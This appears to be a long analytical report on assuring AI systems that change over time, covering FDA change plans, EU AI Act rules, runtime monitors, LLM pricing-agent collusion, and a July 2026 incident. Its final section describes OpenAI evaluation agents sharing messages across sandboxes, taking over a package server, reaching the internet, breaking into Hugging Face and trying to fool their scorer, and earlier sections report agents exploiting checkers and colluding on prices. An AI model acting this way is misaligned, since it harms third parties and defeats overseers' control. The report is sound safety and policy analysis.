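The plan required version 2 to meet the endpoints set for the original device, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, and to show that it was no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. It did not have to be better. The 95% interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so version 2 passed easily.

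The evidence of an improvement is much weaker. The percentages imply that the two versions disagreed on ten of the 300 patients, and that version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. PACE, the betting gate for prompt edits, would finish these ten cases with 6.4 units of money, short of the 20 it requires, although it would have accepted the change early if all eight wins had come first. PACE accepts a new version only if it is shown to be better, whereas Fibresolve's plan lets the manufacturer install one that is shown not to be substantially worse.

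A 10-point margin could let performance decline slowly if the manufacturer compared each update only with the previous one, as could happen in the SEAL experiments. Fibresolve's plan limits this risk by also requiring every update to meet the original endpoints. Comparing every update with the version FDA authorised would limit it further.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that testing on a fixed set of known cases is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for every revision. They acknowledge that reusing the original patients is not an independent validation. One reuse probably does little harm, but repeated reuse would inflate the scores, as it does in self-improvement loops. The set will also become outdated. Its patients entered the underlying registries and trials between 2005 and 2018, so testing on it cannot reveal a problem with newer scanners.

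### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices (5.4%) that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Dabek and colleagues could not identify what keeps manufacturers from using the plans.

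Another count is three times as high. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), including 15 in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found only 34 radiology AI devices with plans up to April 2026. FDA cleared 22 of those in 2025, which leaves 12 for all other years, fewer than the 15 reported for 2024 alone. Poor records may explain part of the discrepancy, since FDA's database and the public summaries did not match for nine of the 34 devices. In all the counts, most AI devices have no plan.

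The public also learns little about the plans that exist. Dabek and colleagues found that 72% of the plans reported a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. But none of the radiology summaries disclosed continuous monitoring of the device's performance or the level of decline that would trigger retraining. An outside assessor therefore can't tell from these summaries whether anyone would notice a device slowly getting worse.

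### The European rules on modification

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach for high-risk AI systems, which include those used in many medical devices and in decisions such as hiring. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements.

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any substantial modification. For systems that keep learning in use, it exempts changes that the provider specified at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation.

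Article 15(4) of the Act also requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Suppose a hospital's software chooses which patients get a scan, and the hospital retrains it on the diagnoses that follow. If the software rarely sends young patients for scans, few of them are diagnosed, and the new training data make the disease look even rarer among the young. The hospital could break this loop by scanning a small random sample of the patients the software would have passed over.

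*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how much detail a provider must give about planned changes. A provider might write only "periodic retraining on new data", which would cover almost anything, or might commit to a named data source and a minimum score. The Act's definition of substantial modification also has no direct equivalent in EU medical device law, so a manufacturer may have to judge the same update under two concepts.

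The FDA reviews every plan for changes before it takes effect. Under the AI Act, providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products do their own conformity assessments, so nobody outside the company has to approve the list of planned changes. Medical devices get more scrutiny because independent bodies already assess most of the riskier ones.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, The National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

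### A monitor that takes over in time

A change plan still depends on testing the component that changes. Runtime assurance, a method from aviation, avoids much of that testing. An unverified controller normally operates the vehicle while a simple, verified monitor tracks the vehicle's speed, position and surroundings. If the vehicle is about to reach a state from which no safe outcome is possible, the monitor switches control to an equally simple backup controller.

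The difficult part is timing. Suppose a robot vehicle drives at speed *v* towards a line it must not cross. The backup can only brake, with deceleration *a*, and the brakes take effect after a delay τ. The monitor must act when the distance to the line is still at least

d = vτ + v²/(2a)

At 20 m/s, with braking at 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.5 s, the vehicle covers 10 m before the brakes take effect and 40 m while stopping. The monitor therefore has to act at least 50 m before the line. If it acts when the vehicle is 49 m away, the vehicle will cross the line at about 3 m/s, even though it was still on the safe side when the monitor acted.

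The engineers must also choose the right assumptions for the worst case.

| Conditions | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| 20 m/s, braking at 5 m/s², 0.5 s delay | 50 m |
| The controller accelerates at 3 m/s² during the delay | 57 m |
| A wet surface halves the braking | 90 m |
| The vehicle travels at 40 m/s | 180 m |

The formula does not depend on how the controller makes decisions, so the developer can retrain the controller every night and the proof will remain valid as long as the speed, brakes, delay and measured distance stay within the assumed limits. This is a major advantage over a record of clean trials, which is evidence only for the version tested.

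A new controller can still change the overall risk by relying on the monitor more often. Suppose the monitor and backup fail in one of every 10,000 interventions. If the controller needs an intervention every 1,000 hours, the vehicle will cross the line about once in 10 million hours. If an update makes the controller need one every 10 hours, the vehicle will cross the line about once in 100,000 hours, even though the monitor is unchanged. Interventions are much more frequent than accidents, so an operator can measure the intervention rate after each update and withdraw a version that causes too many.

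The US Air Force has used a system of this kind on F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft must recover immediately to avoid the ground, perhaps because the pilot has fainted in a tight turn, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. By 2019 the Air Force had credited it with saving at least seven pilots.

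That record is strong evidence that such a monitor can work in service. But a count of rescues leaves out the times the system failed to act or acted unnecessarily, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The monitor also overrides a human pilot, not a learning system, and the ground is easier to monitor than most hazards because it is fixed and mapped.

### Trusting the guard or trusting the learner

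The two methods rely on different components. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of how much assurance credit engineers give to the AI itself. At the trustworthiness end, engineers seek to justify confidence in the AI component through training, testing and built-in restrictions. At the dependability end, engineers give the AI no credit and rely on guards around it. Fibresolve's change plan is close to the trustworthiness end, although a doctor still interprets each result, and the F-16 system is close to the dependability end.

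Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the dependability end for serious risks. They distinguish between preventing faults, tolerating faults so that they don't cause harm, and recovering after a failure. They consider prevention out of reach for machine learning at present and call the proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative, so guards have to keep faults from causing harm. Engineers used similar methods when they had to put commercial software of uncertain quality into critical systems such as cars.

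Bloomfield and Rushby's main reservation is that a guard may need machine learning to perceive the world. A self-driving car's guard can calculate a stopping distance with simple arithmetic, but that doesn't help if the guard fails to detect a pedestrian. They therefore conclude that many systems need both perspectives. They propose layering guards, so that a guard that uses AI has a simpler or different one behind it, with conventional engineering at the bottom.

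They also examine ways to put less trust in each perceiving component. One is diversity, or using several detectors that work differently. Suppose a camera system and a radar system each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses were independent, both systems would miss the same one pedestrian in a million. But if the radar also missed a tenth of the pedestrians that the camera missed, because both have trouble with people partly hidden by parked cars, both would miss one in 10,000. Engineers can also divide the system's operating conditions into small sets, such as a particular junction in daylight, and assure perception within each.

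Bloomfield and Rushby warn that accidents often follow when designers draw a system's boundary too narrowly. They cite Jatho and colleagues, who analysed the hazards of an AI system that monitored prescriptions and found previously unrecognised ones once they included the people and institutions around it. A guard restricted to the machine's immediate surroundings would not cover such hazards.

### Applying these methods to general-purpose agents

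Change plans depend on manufacturers knowing what they will change. Fibresolve's developers made one specified modification to software with a single task, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine is designed to find modifications that its designers did not think of. A developer could cover every possible change with broad categories, such as "edits to the prompt", but the regulator would learn almost nothing about the effects, because that category would include both a clearer description of a tool and the instruction that made Hyperagents switch off a security check.

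FDA already faces a milder form of this problem with generative AI. In August 2026, it asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that FDA's concerns include changes to the underlying model, prompts, information retrieval, guardrails and the logic that coordinates the parts. FDA is considering how change plans might cover such changes. A manufacturer may not control the most important change, because many products rely on a model that another company can update.

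Lenz, a specialist in medical device regulation, adds in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that such a product may drift without any distinct modification, in which case nothing would prompt the manufacturer to run the tests in its protocol. FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards, though Lenz writes that in her experience it has been reluctant to do this. According to Covington, FDA also asks whether agents that plan and carry out tasks need extra oversight, but proposes no separate framework for them. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of June 2026, FDA appeared not to have authorised any generative AI device.

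Runtime assurance has a different difficulty. Its monitor needs a definition of the unsafe state, a way to measure how close the system is to that state, and a backup action that works. A general-purpose office agent may provide none of these. Whether an email reveals a trade secret depends on who receives it and what they already know. The agent does not approach the disclosure gradually, so the monitor has no distance to track, and stopping the agent after the email is sent does not retrieve it. Stopping can also cause damage, for instance if the agent has moved half of a company's records to a new database. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise note that tolerating faults depends on well-defined requirements, and that recovery does not directly apply when a failure is irreversible.

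A capable agent might also evade its monitor. The driving controller can be wrong about the line, but it does not try to avoid being monitored. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol showed that a language model can find and exploit flaws in the system that checks it. A proof that the monitor responds correctly to every action it detects does not help if the agent can act undetected.

### Where a narrower use could work

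Both methods are more promising for agents whose job and set of actions are limited. For example, the owner of an agent that handles refunds for an online shop might want to improve its prompts and tools but never lose more than $5,000 a day to bad refunds.

A guard can enforce the $5,000 daily limit without understanding the refunds. Suppose the agent can issue up to 20 refunds a minute, each worth at most $50, and an order to stop takes three minutes to reach the payment company. The agent could pay out another $3,000 in that time, so the guard has to act when the day's total reaches $2,000. This is the stopping-distance calculation with money in place of metres. Unlike a moving vehicle, though, software can be designed to remove the delay. If every refund must pass through the guard before any money moves, the guard can allow the full $5,000.

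Because the guard limits the possible loss, the owner can accept less certainty about each update. A change plan could permit revisions to the agent's instructions and its order-lookup tool, provided each new version did no worse than the approved one on a hidden set of recent cases. Any change that gave the agent a new tool, raised the $50 limit or altered the tests would need fresh approval. The agent could propose updates itself if it had no access to the guard, the payment credentials or the hidden cases.

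The guard would still let the agent refund the wrong customers every day, up to the limit. The hidden cases might reveal this, and customer complaints probably would. Rude or misleading messages would need another safeguard, since the guard checks only payments. The same approach would suit an agent that can restart servers from an approved list, or one that edits a copy of a website the owner can restore. It is much less suitable for an agent with open access to email and the internet, because a list of permitted actions would either exclude most of the agent's work or allow actions whose harm the guard can't detect.

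## Pricing agents: acceptable alone, harmful together

A guard that limits one agent's actions cannot prevent harm that comes from the permitted actions of several agents. Pricing is the best-studied example. If one shop's software charges a high price, it does little harm as long as customers can buy from the shop next door. But if both shops' programs keep their prices high because the other does, customers pay more even though neither program has broken a rule. Economists can calculate what prices would be under competition and under monopoly, so they can measure this harm more exactly than most other harms.

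### Algorithms that learned to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market with two sellers whose products cost $1 each to make. Customers buy one product or neither, depending on the prices. The table shows each seller's profit in one period, calculated from the demand formula.

| Seller A's price | Seller B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
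|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| $1.92 | $1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| $1.65 | $1.92 | 41 | 20 |

When both sellers charge $1.47, neither can earn more in that period by changing only its own price. This is the Nash equilibrium, which serves as the competitive benchmark. A monopolist that owned both products would charge $1.92 for each. Two separate sellers would also maximize their combined profit at $1.92, but either could then earn more for a while by undercutting the other.

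Each seller used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The algorithm keeps a table of how profitable each of 15 possible prices would be in the long run, given the two prices charged in the previous period. This makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period the algorithm revises one of them:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next period)

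Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on future profits. The algorithm usually chooses the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, less often over time. The two algorithms had no information about demand, no instruction to cooperate and no way to communicate.

Calvano and colleagues measured how far the sellers' average profit rose from the competitive level (0%) towards the monopoly level (100%). Across 10,000 combinations of settings, the sellers ended between 70% and 90% on this scale.

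High prices alone would not prove collusion, because the algorithms might have failed to discover that undercutting pays. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging $1.78, the other seller cut its own price to about $1.54 in response. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The other seller's response, which economists call punishment, made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the algorithms had no memory of past prices, and so could not punish, profits stayed close to the competitive level.

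An assessor who read either program would find an ordinary learning rule and no plan to collude. The plan exists only in the two tables that the programs have after learning, and each table makes sense only as a response to the other.

### Language models reach high prices sooner

With mid-range settings, Q-learning sellers needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is eight years if prices change every five minutes. Critics therefore doubted that such collusion would ever occur among real firms. Calvano and colleagues replied that prices begin to rise much earlier and that firms could train their algorithms in simulation first.

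Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave a stronger reply in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. They replaced the Q-learning sellers with language models that needed no training in the market, and first tested each model as a seller without competitors. GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three runs, and the other four models never did. An assessor who wanted a competent pricing agent would have chosen GPT-4 on this evidence, as Fish and colleagues did.

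Two GPT-4 agents then set prices in the same market for 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales, and could leave notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The average price was $1.69 under the version that added that lower prices usually sell more. The other version, which repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, led to even higher prices and to profits close to those of a monopoly.

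The agents' notes may partly explain why. Fish and colleagues restarted runs at various points and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence. The agent's next price averaged about 4 cents higher when the sentence was about avoiding a price war, and about 4 cents lower when it recommended undercutting.

Asking the model about its intentions would not have helped. GPT-4 told a user that it would not help them collude with other sellers. Two neighboring shopkeepers could both accept this answer in good faith, and their customers would still overpay.

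In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was $1.79, and profits were 43% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. The problem persisted with this more capable model, although profits were lower than GPT-4's under the same instructions.

### How much depends on the setting

These results are far from universal. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination, in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. After 10 million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices. Q-learning was not among the seven, so its tendency to collude may be unusual.

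Bichler and colleagues also varied how a seller uses a language model. When the model chose a price every period from the full history, including its rival's prices, two such sellers kept prices high. When it assigned probabilities to a range of prices every 25 periods, based on a summary of its own profits, prices moved towards the competitive level. They conclude that an auditor who examines only the prompt and the model will miss much of what determines the outcome.

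In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the sellers differ. Most of their agents ran on versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open model.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one that values only immediate profit | 10% |
| One with more access to its rival's past prices than the other | 7% |
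| One on a larger model, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Keppo and colleagues regard collusion as fragile in the varied conditions of real markets. That is reassuring for competition policy, but it makes certification harder, because the same patient agent would be part of a nearly competitive market or a badly overpriced one depending on who else was selling. Testing agents in pairs would not be enough either, because prices rose with a third agent and fell with a fourth.

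Evidence from actual shops is scarcer. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that where two stations competed, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. This matches the pattern in the simulations, though the researchers could not observe how the software worked.

### A market of four different models

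Lee's own experiment is the best recent evidence that a mixed group can behave differently from groups of identical members. It used inexpensive Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Each market had four sellers and ran for 200 periods, with 20 runs of each combination.

When all four sellers used the same model, Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, Gemini sellers 72%, DeepSeek sellers 24% and GPT sellers none. The GPT sellers' prices drifted above even the monopoly level, so they lost customers and profit.

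Mixing models had no consistent effect on collusion. Markets with Gemini were more collusive than expected from their members' single-model markets, because Gemini opened with the highest prices and gave the others a level to follow. Markets with Claude were less collusive than expected. Two GPT sellers were enough to stop prices from settling in any market. Only the market with one seller of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

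DeepSeek agents raised prices only modestly when they competed with each other, but they took the largest share of the profit in markets with different models. Gemini did the most to raise prices in these mixed markets but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, because they undercut it by a few cents and it seldom responded. A regulator who penalised only the seller that led the price increases would therefore miss the sellers that gained most.

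These were small models with one set of instructions, and larger ones may behave differently. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in multi-agent systems, warns that a failure observed in a group need not result from interaction, and GPT's drifting prices illustrate this. To find out whether interaction caused a failure, a researcher has to run the same agent alone, as Fish and colleagues did, or against sellers with fixed prices.

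### Two valid certificates and a failed group

Engineers have a formal method for reasoning from parts to a whole, called assume-guarantee reasoning. The assessor verifies each part on the assumption that its surroundings behave in a certain way, then checks that the other parts satisfy this assumption. For an agent M, an assumption A and a guarantee G, the notation

⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩

means that M satisfies G whenever its surroundings satisfy A. If M₁ guarantees what M₂ assumes, and M₂ guarantees what M₁ assumes, the assessor may be able to combine the two certificates.

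Suppose two shops each use an agent that charges whatever its rival charged in the previous period. An assessor certifies that each agent will charge at most $1.50 if its rival's last price was at most $1.50. This is true of both agents, and any number of tests against competitive rivals would confirm it.

Now both agents open at $1.90. Each copies the other's price in every later period, so the price stays at $1.90 and customers overpay indefinitely. Both certificates remain valid because each assumes a rival that charges no more than $1.50, and the other agent's price violates that assumption.

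Each agent's certificate guarantees exactly what the other's assumes, so the reasoning is circular unless it has a starting point. In this example, the assessor can repair the proof by also verifying that both agents open at $1.50 or less. Both second-period prices are then at most $1.50, which ensures the same for the third period, and so on.

Real pricing agents are harder to verify because nobody can describe their behaviour so simply. Fish and colleagues' instructions also encouraged the agents to explore different prices, so an agent might raise its price even when its rival had not. The assessor would have to verify that the assumptions hold at every step, or enforce a price limit from outside the agents.

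Two recent papers prove that a group can be unsafe even when each member is safe. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) deals with harms that require a combination of abilities. For example, one office agent can read the payroll but cannot send email outside the company, while another can send email but cannot read the payroll. Neither can leak salaries alone, but together they can. The paper concludes that checking components separately can never formally guarantee that the whole system is safe, however well built the components are. That conclusion is too strong if the checks include conditions on what the agents may pass to one another. A rule that payroll data never reaches the email agent would prevent the leak.

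*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs two families of numbered agents, each safe alone. An agent from one family is unsafe with an agent from the other only if their numbers match. If each family had 1,000 members, an assessor could test one agent with 999 partners from the other family and still miss the one dangerous match.

### How many groups there are to test

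An assessor could avoid assumptions by testing every group directly, but the number of groups grows quickly. Among *n* agents there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more.

| Agents | Pairs | Groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |

Testing ten agents at 3,000 trials per group, the number that supports a failure rate below 0.1%, would take about 3 million trials. These figures assume that any agents might meet and that all are different. Ten identical agents would form only nine kinds of group, one for each size from two to ten. But several sellers may use the same model, which adds combinations. Lee's four models can fill a four-seller market in 35 ways, of which the experiment covered 11. It included no market with three sellers on one model and one on another, a mix that a dominant provider could easily produce.

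*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends running the agents together, set up as they will operate, for many rounds in a controlled environment, since some failures take time to develop. A company can do this with its own agents, but competing shops have little reason to give theirs to a common tester. Calvano and colleagues point out that competition authorities and courts could demand the algorithms and test them in a simulation of the industry. Such tests would help once suspicion arises, but they would not certify the agents in advance.

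### Shared models and shared mistakes

Two agents built on the same language model share the same weights, even when their instructions differ. A question that misleads one is therefore more likely to mislead the other, and a flaw in the model may affect every agent built on it at once.

As with a camera and a radar that miss the same pedestrians, this weakens redundancy, the practice of using several components so that one can fail safely. Reliability engineers allow for shared causes by splitting the failure rate *p*, with a fraction β of failures affecting every agent at once. The chance that all *n* agents fail is then approximately

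βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If *p* is 1% and β is 10%, three agents all fail on about one task in a thousand, compared with one in a million if their failures were independent. Adding agents barely helps, because the first term doesn't depend on the number of agents.

Agents that check one another have the same weakness. Suppose a bookkeeping agent makes an error in 2% of entries and a second agent catches 90% of those errors, leaving 0.2% of entries wrong. If both agents use the same model, the checker may catch only 40% of the errors that model tends to make, leaving 1.2% of entries wrong. In Roesner and Kohno's experiments with Qwen, for instance, all three language-model reviewers approved the same insecure instruction. An assessor could easily miss this weakness by testing the bookkeeping checker on errors that people invented, because it might still catch 90% of those. A better test uses real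 mistakes made by the agent it will check.

Using agents from different providers should make their failures less alike, but it does not make them independent. Fish and colleagues report that in a later study of theirs, Claude, Gemini and OpenAI models all tended to set high prices, to varying degrees. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied sellers that choose quantities instead of prices. According to Lee, it found that two sellers colluded about as much whether their models came from the same provider or different ones. Outside enforcement reduced collusion, but an instruction not to collude did not.

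### Other ways for a group to fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists collusion as one of three kinds of failure. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete. In conflict, agents with different goals do damage by failing to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents fail even though they have the same goal, as when two delivery robots run by the same company block each other in a corridor.

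Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors. The examples in the table apply them to pricing.

| Risk factor | Example among pricing agents |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent misreads a rival's clearance sale as the start of a price war |
| Network effects | A mistaken price at one shop spreads to every shop whose agent follows it |
| Selection pressures | Owners keep the most profitable agents, which may be those that avoid competing |
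| Destabilising dynamics | Agents keep reacting to one another and prices never settle, as in Lee's markets with GPT |
| Commitment and trust | An agent's reliable threat to match any price cut discourages rivals from cutting |
| Emergent agency | A group acts like a cartel although no member has that aim |
| Multi-agent security | An attacker posts false prices that many agents copy |

A test designed for one of these hazards may miss the others. Measuring average prices, for example, would reveal a cartel but could miss large swings around a normal average. Standard 12 of the AIWS scheme covers several such hazards.

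The agents in the pricing experiments also could respond only to prices, whereas the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 exchanged messages. Fish and colleagues cite an Andon Labs experiment in which language models colluded through other means of communication, so their own results may understate the problem.

### When one member changes

To test what happens when a group's membership changes, Calvano and colleagues took algorithms that had finished learning and gave each a new partner that had learned the same way with a different algorithm. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because each algorithm had learned to coordinate with one particular rival. The gain then recovered to somewhat below its original level, in less than a tenth of the time the original learning had taken.

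An assessor who tested the new pair immediately would have seen nearly competitive prices and might have approved it shortly before collusion returned. The old evidence would also have been wrong, but only about the first few periods. The algorithms also revised their strategies in response to their new partners, so when one member of a group updates itself, the others may change too, even if nobody has edited their code.

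If one agent in a group of ten changes, the assessor would have to repeat every test that included the old version, or show that the change could not affect the results. This covers 9 of the 45 pair tests and 511 of the 1,013 group tests. The other 502 group tests still apply, provided that the remaining nine agents have not adapted to the updated one. If a second agent changes as well, only 247 of the original group tests still apply. The test of all ten together, which best represents the actual system, no longer applies after the first change.

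Assume-guarantee certificates are more likely to remain valid when an agent is updated. If the new version satisfies the same guarantee under the same assumption, the assessor can substitute it without testing every group again. In the price-copying example, a shop could replace its agent with any other that opened at $1.50 or less and never exceeded $1.50 unless its rival had already done so, and the proof for the pair would still hold. But the proof would cover only the price limit, so a new kind of harm, such as the agents dividing customers between them, would need its own guarantee.

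Limits enforced outside the agents can also survive an update. If every sale had to pass through a marketplace that rejected prices above $1.50, no change in the sellers' software could raise prices above that limit. Choosing the limit would be harder in a real marketplace than in the simulation, where the competitive price is known exactly. The marketplace would have to estimate that price from costs and demand that sellers may conceal, and revise it whenever costs or demand changed.

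## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident and the verification of agent groups

Economists put the pricing agents in the same market. In July 2026, AI agents found a way to communicate even though OpenAI was testing them separately. Hundreds of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, gives an outside account based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both of which study risks from AI.

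### What OpenAI was testing

OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could hack to decide what safeguards they needed. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a specified vulnerability in a program to obtain a piece of secret data called a flag. An automatic scorer then checks the flag. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block such work because they would have hidden the models' full ability.

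About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed computing environment with no direct internet access. The agents could install software from an internal server that held copies of public packages. Every sandbox used the same server, and until early July many used the same login.

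| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on the package server asking for a missing file. Other agents find such notes and add their own. |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the server. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the agents' message board. On-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | Heavy traffic from the agents makes the server fail. OpenAI discovers the compromise and rebuilds the server. |
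| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start new message boards through other features of the server. |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and posts them for the others. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion. |
| 19 July | An alert about the package server leads OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation. |
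| 20–21 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and tells the public. |

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in the way Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets. They ran their own code on 41 production workers, the processes that handle datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

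OpenAI learned of its role almost by accident. On 20 July, it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere and contacted the company so it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to a break-in on its systems.

### Why single runs could not show the danger

The evaluation assumed that its runs were independent, meaning that nothing an agent did could affect another agent's run. Much of the value of a large test depends on this assumption. If 1,200 independent runs are free of some fault, the 3/*n* rule supports a fault rate below 0.25%. If the runs influence one another, they contain less information than their number suggests. Statisticians often estimate the loss with

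effective number of runs = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same group. With all 1,200 runs in one group and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number is about 10. Ten clean runs support only a fault rate below roughly 26%.

Independent runs would also have failed to reveal what the group could do, because its members could share discoveries. Suppose an attack needs three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1 in 500 chance of making each one. An agent working alone has a 1 in 125 million chance of making all three. Across 1,200 isolated runs, the chance that at least one agent makes all three is about 1 in 100,000. If the 1,200 agents share everything they find, the group has a 91% chance of making each discovery and a 75% chance of making all three.

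The real discoveries were less evenly spread among the agents than in this example. One agent found the credentials and, the next morning, found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose files. Another agent reproduced that method and posted it, and hundreds of others switched to the attack. A third was the first to run its own commands on the servers. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. They add that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped.

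Some experiments made sense only for a group. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't watch the scorer run. Several agents left behind small programs that would report to the board when the scorer ran. Others volunteered to crash their own target programs to see what would happen, although this almost guaranteed that they would fail their tasks. A test that scored each run separately would have recorded these agents as failures.

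The agents also influenced one another's reasoning. Many noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. Testing an agent alone would miss this influence because the agent would have no peers to follow.

Two other assumptions failed. One was that the tasks could be solved. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no model has ever found a solution, and the benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited in the required way. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

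The other assumption, that rebuilding the server would give the evaluation a clean start, proved wrong. The rebuild removed the old messages and closed the route that agents had used to become administrators, but the research model had trained during the weeks when the earlier message board was available. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication had increased sharply during one of the model's training runs. Agents started another board less than a day after the first of the new runs began. The behaviour survived a repair that dealt only with its visible results, as the insecure instruction did in the self-editing agents.

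### What seemed to motivate the agents

Within hours of starting the main board, the agents worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts, the records of their actions, to check that they had used the intended vulnerability. They spent days looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI had not set up. They could have received full marks by submitting the calculated flags, and OpenAI might then have credited them with hacking skills they had not used.

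Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand the scorer, rather than to steal answers. They had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
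| Helping other agents | 21 |

An agent could have several reasons, but the classifier also labeled one as the main reason. This was the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI's report emphasizes solutions more and describes the agents as trying to steal them from Hugging Face. The two accounts are compatible, because an agent that wanted to see other runs might have used them for either purpose. The difference matters less than it seems for designing the next evaluation, because removing impossible tasks would weaken both motives, while hiding the answers better would deal with only one.

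The investigators had limited confidence in these figures. They did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and the classifier was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but could not rule them out. Like the bookkeeping checker, Sol may also have shared the blind spots of the agents it reviewed.

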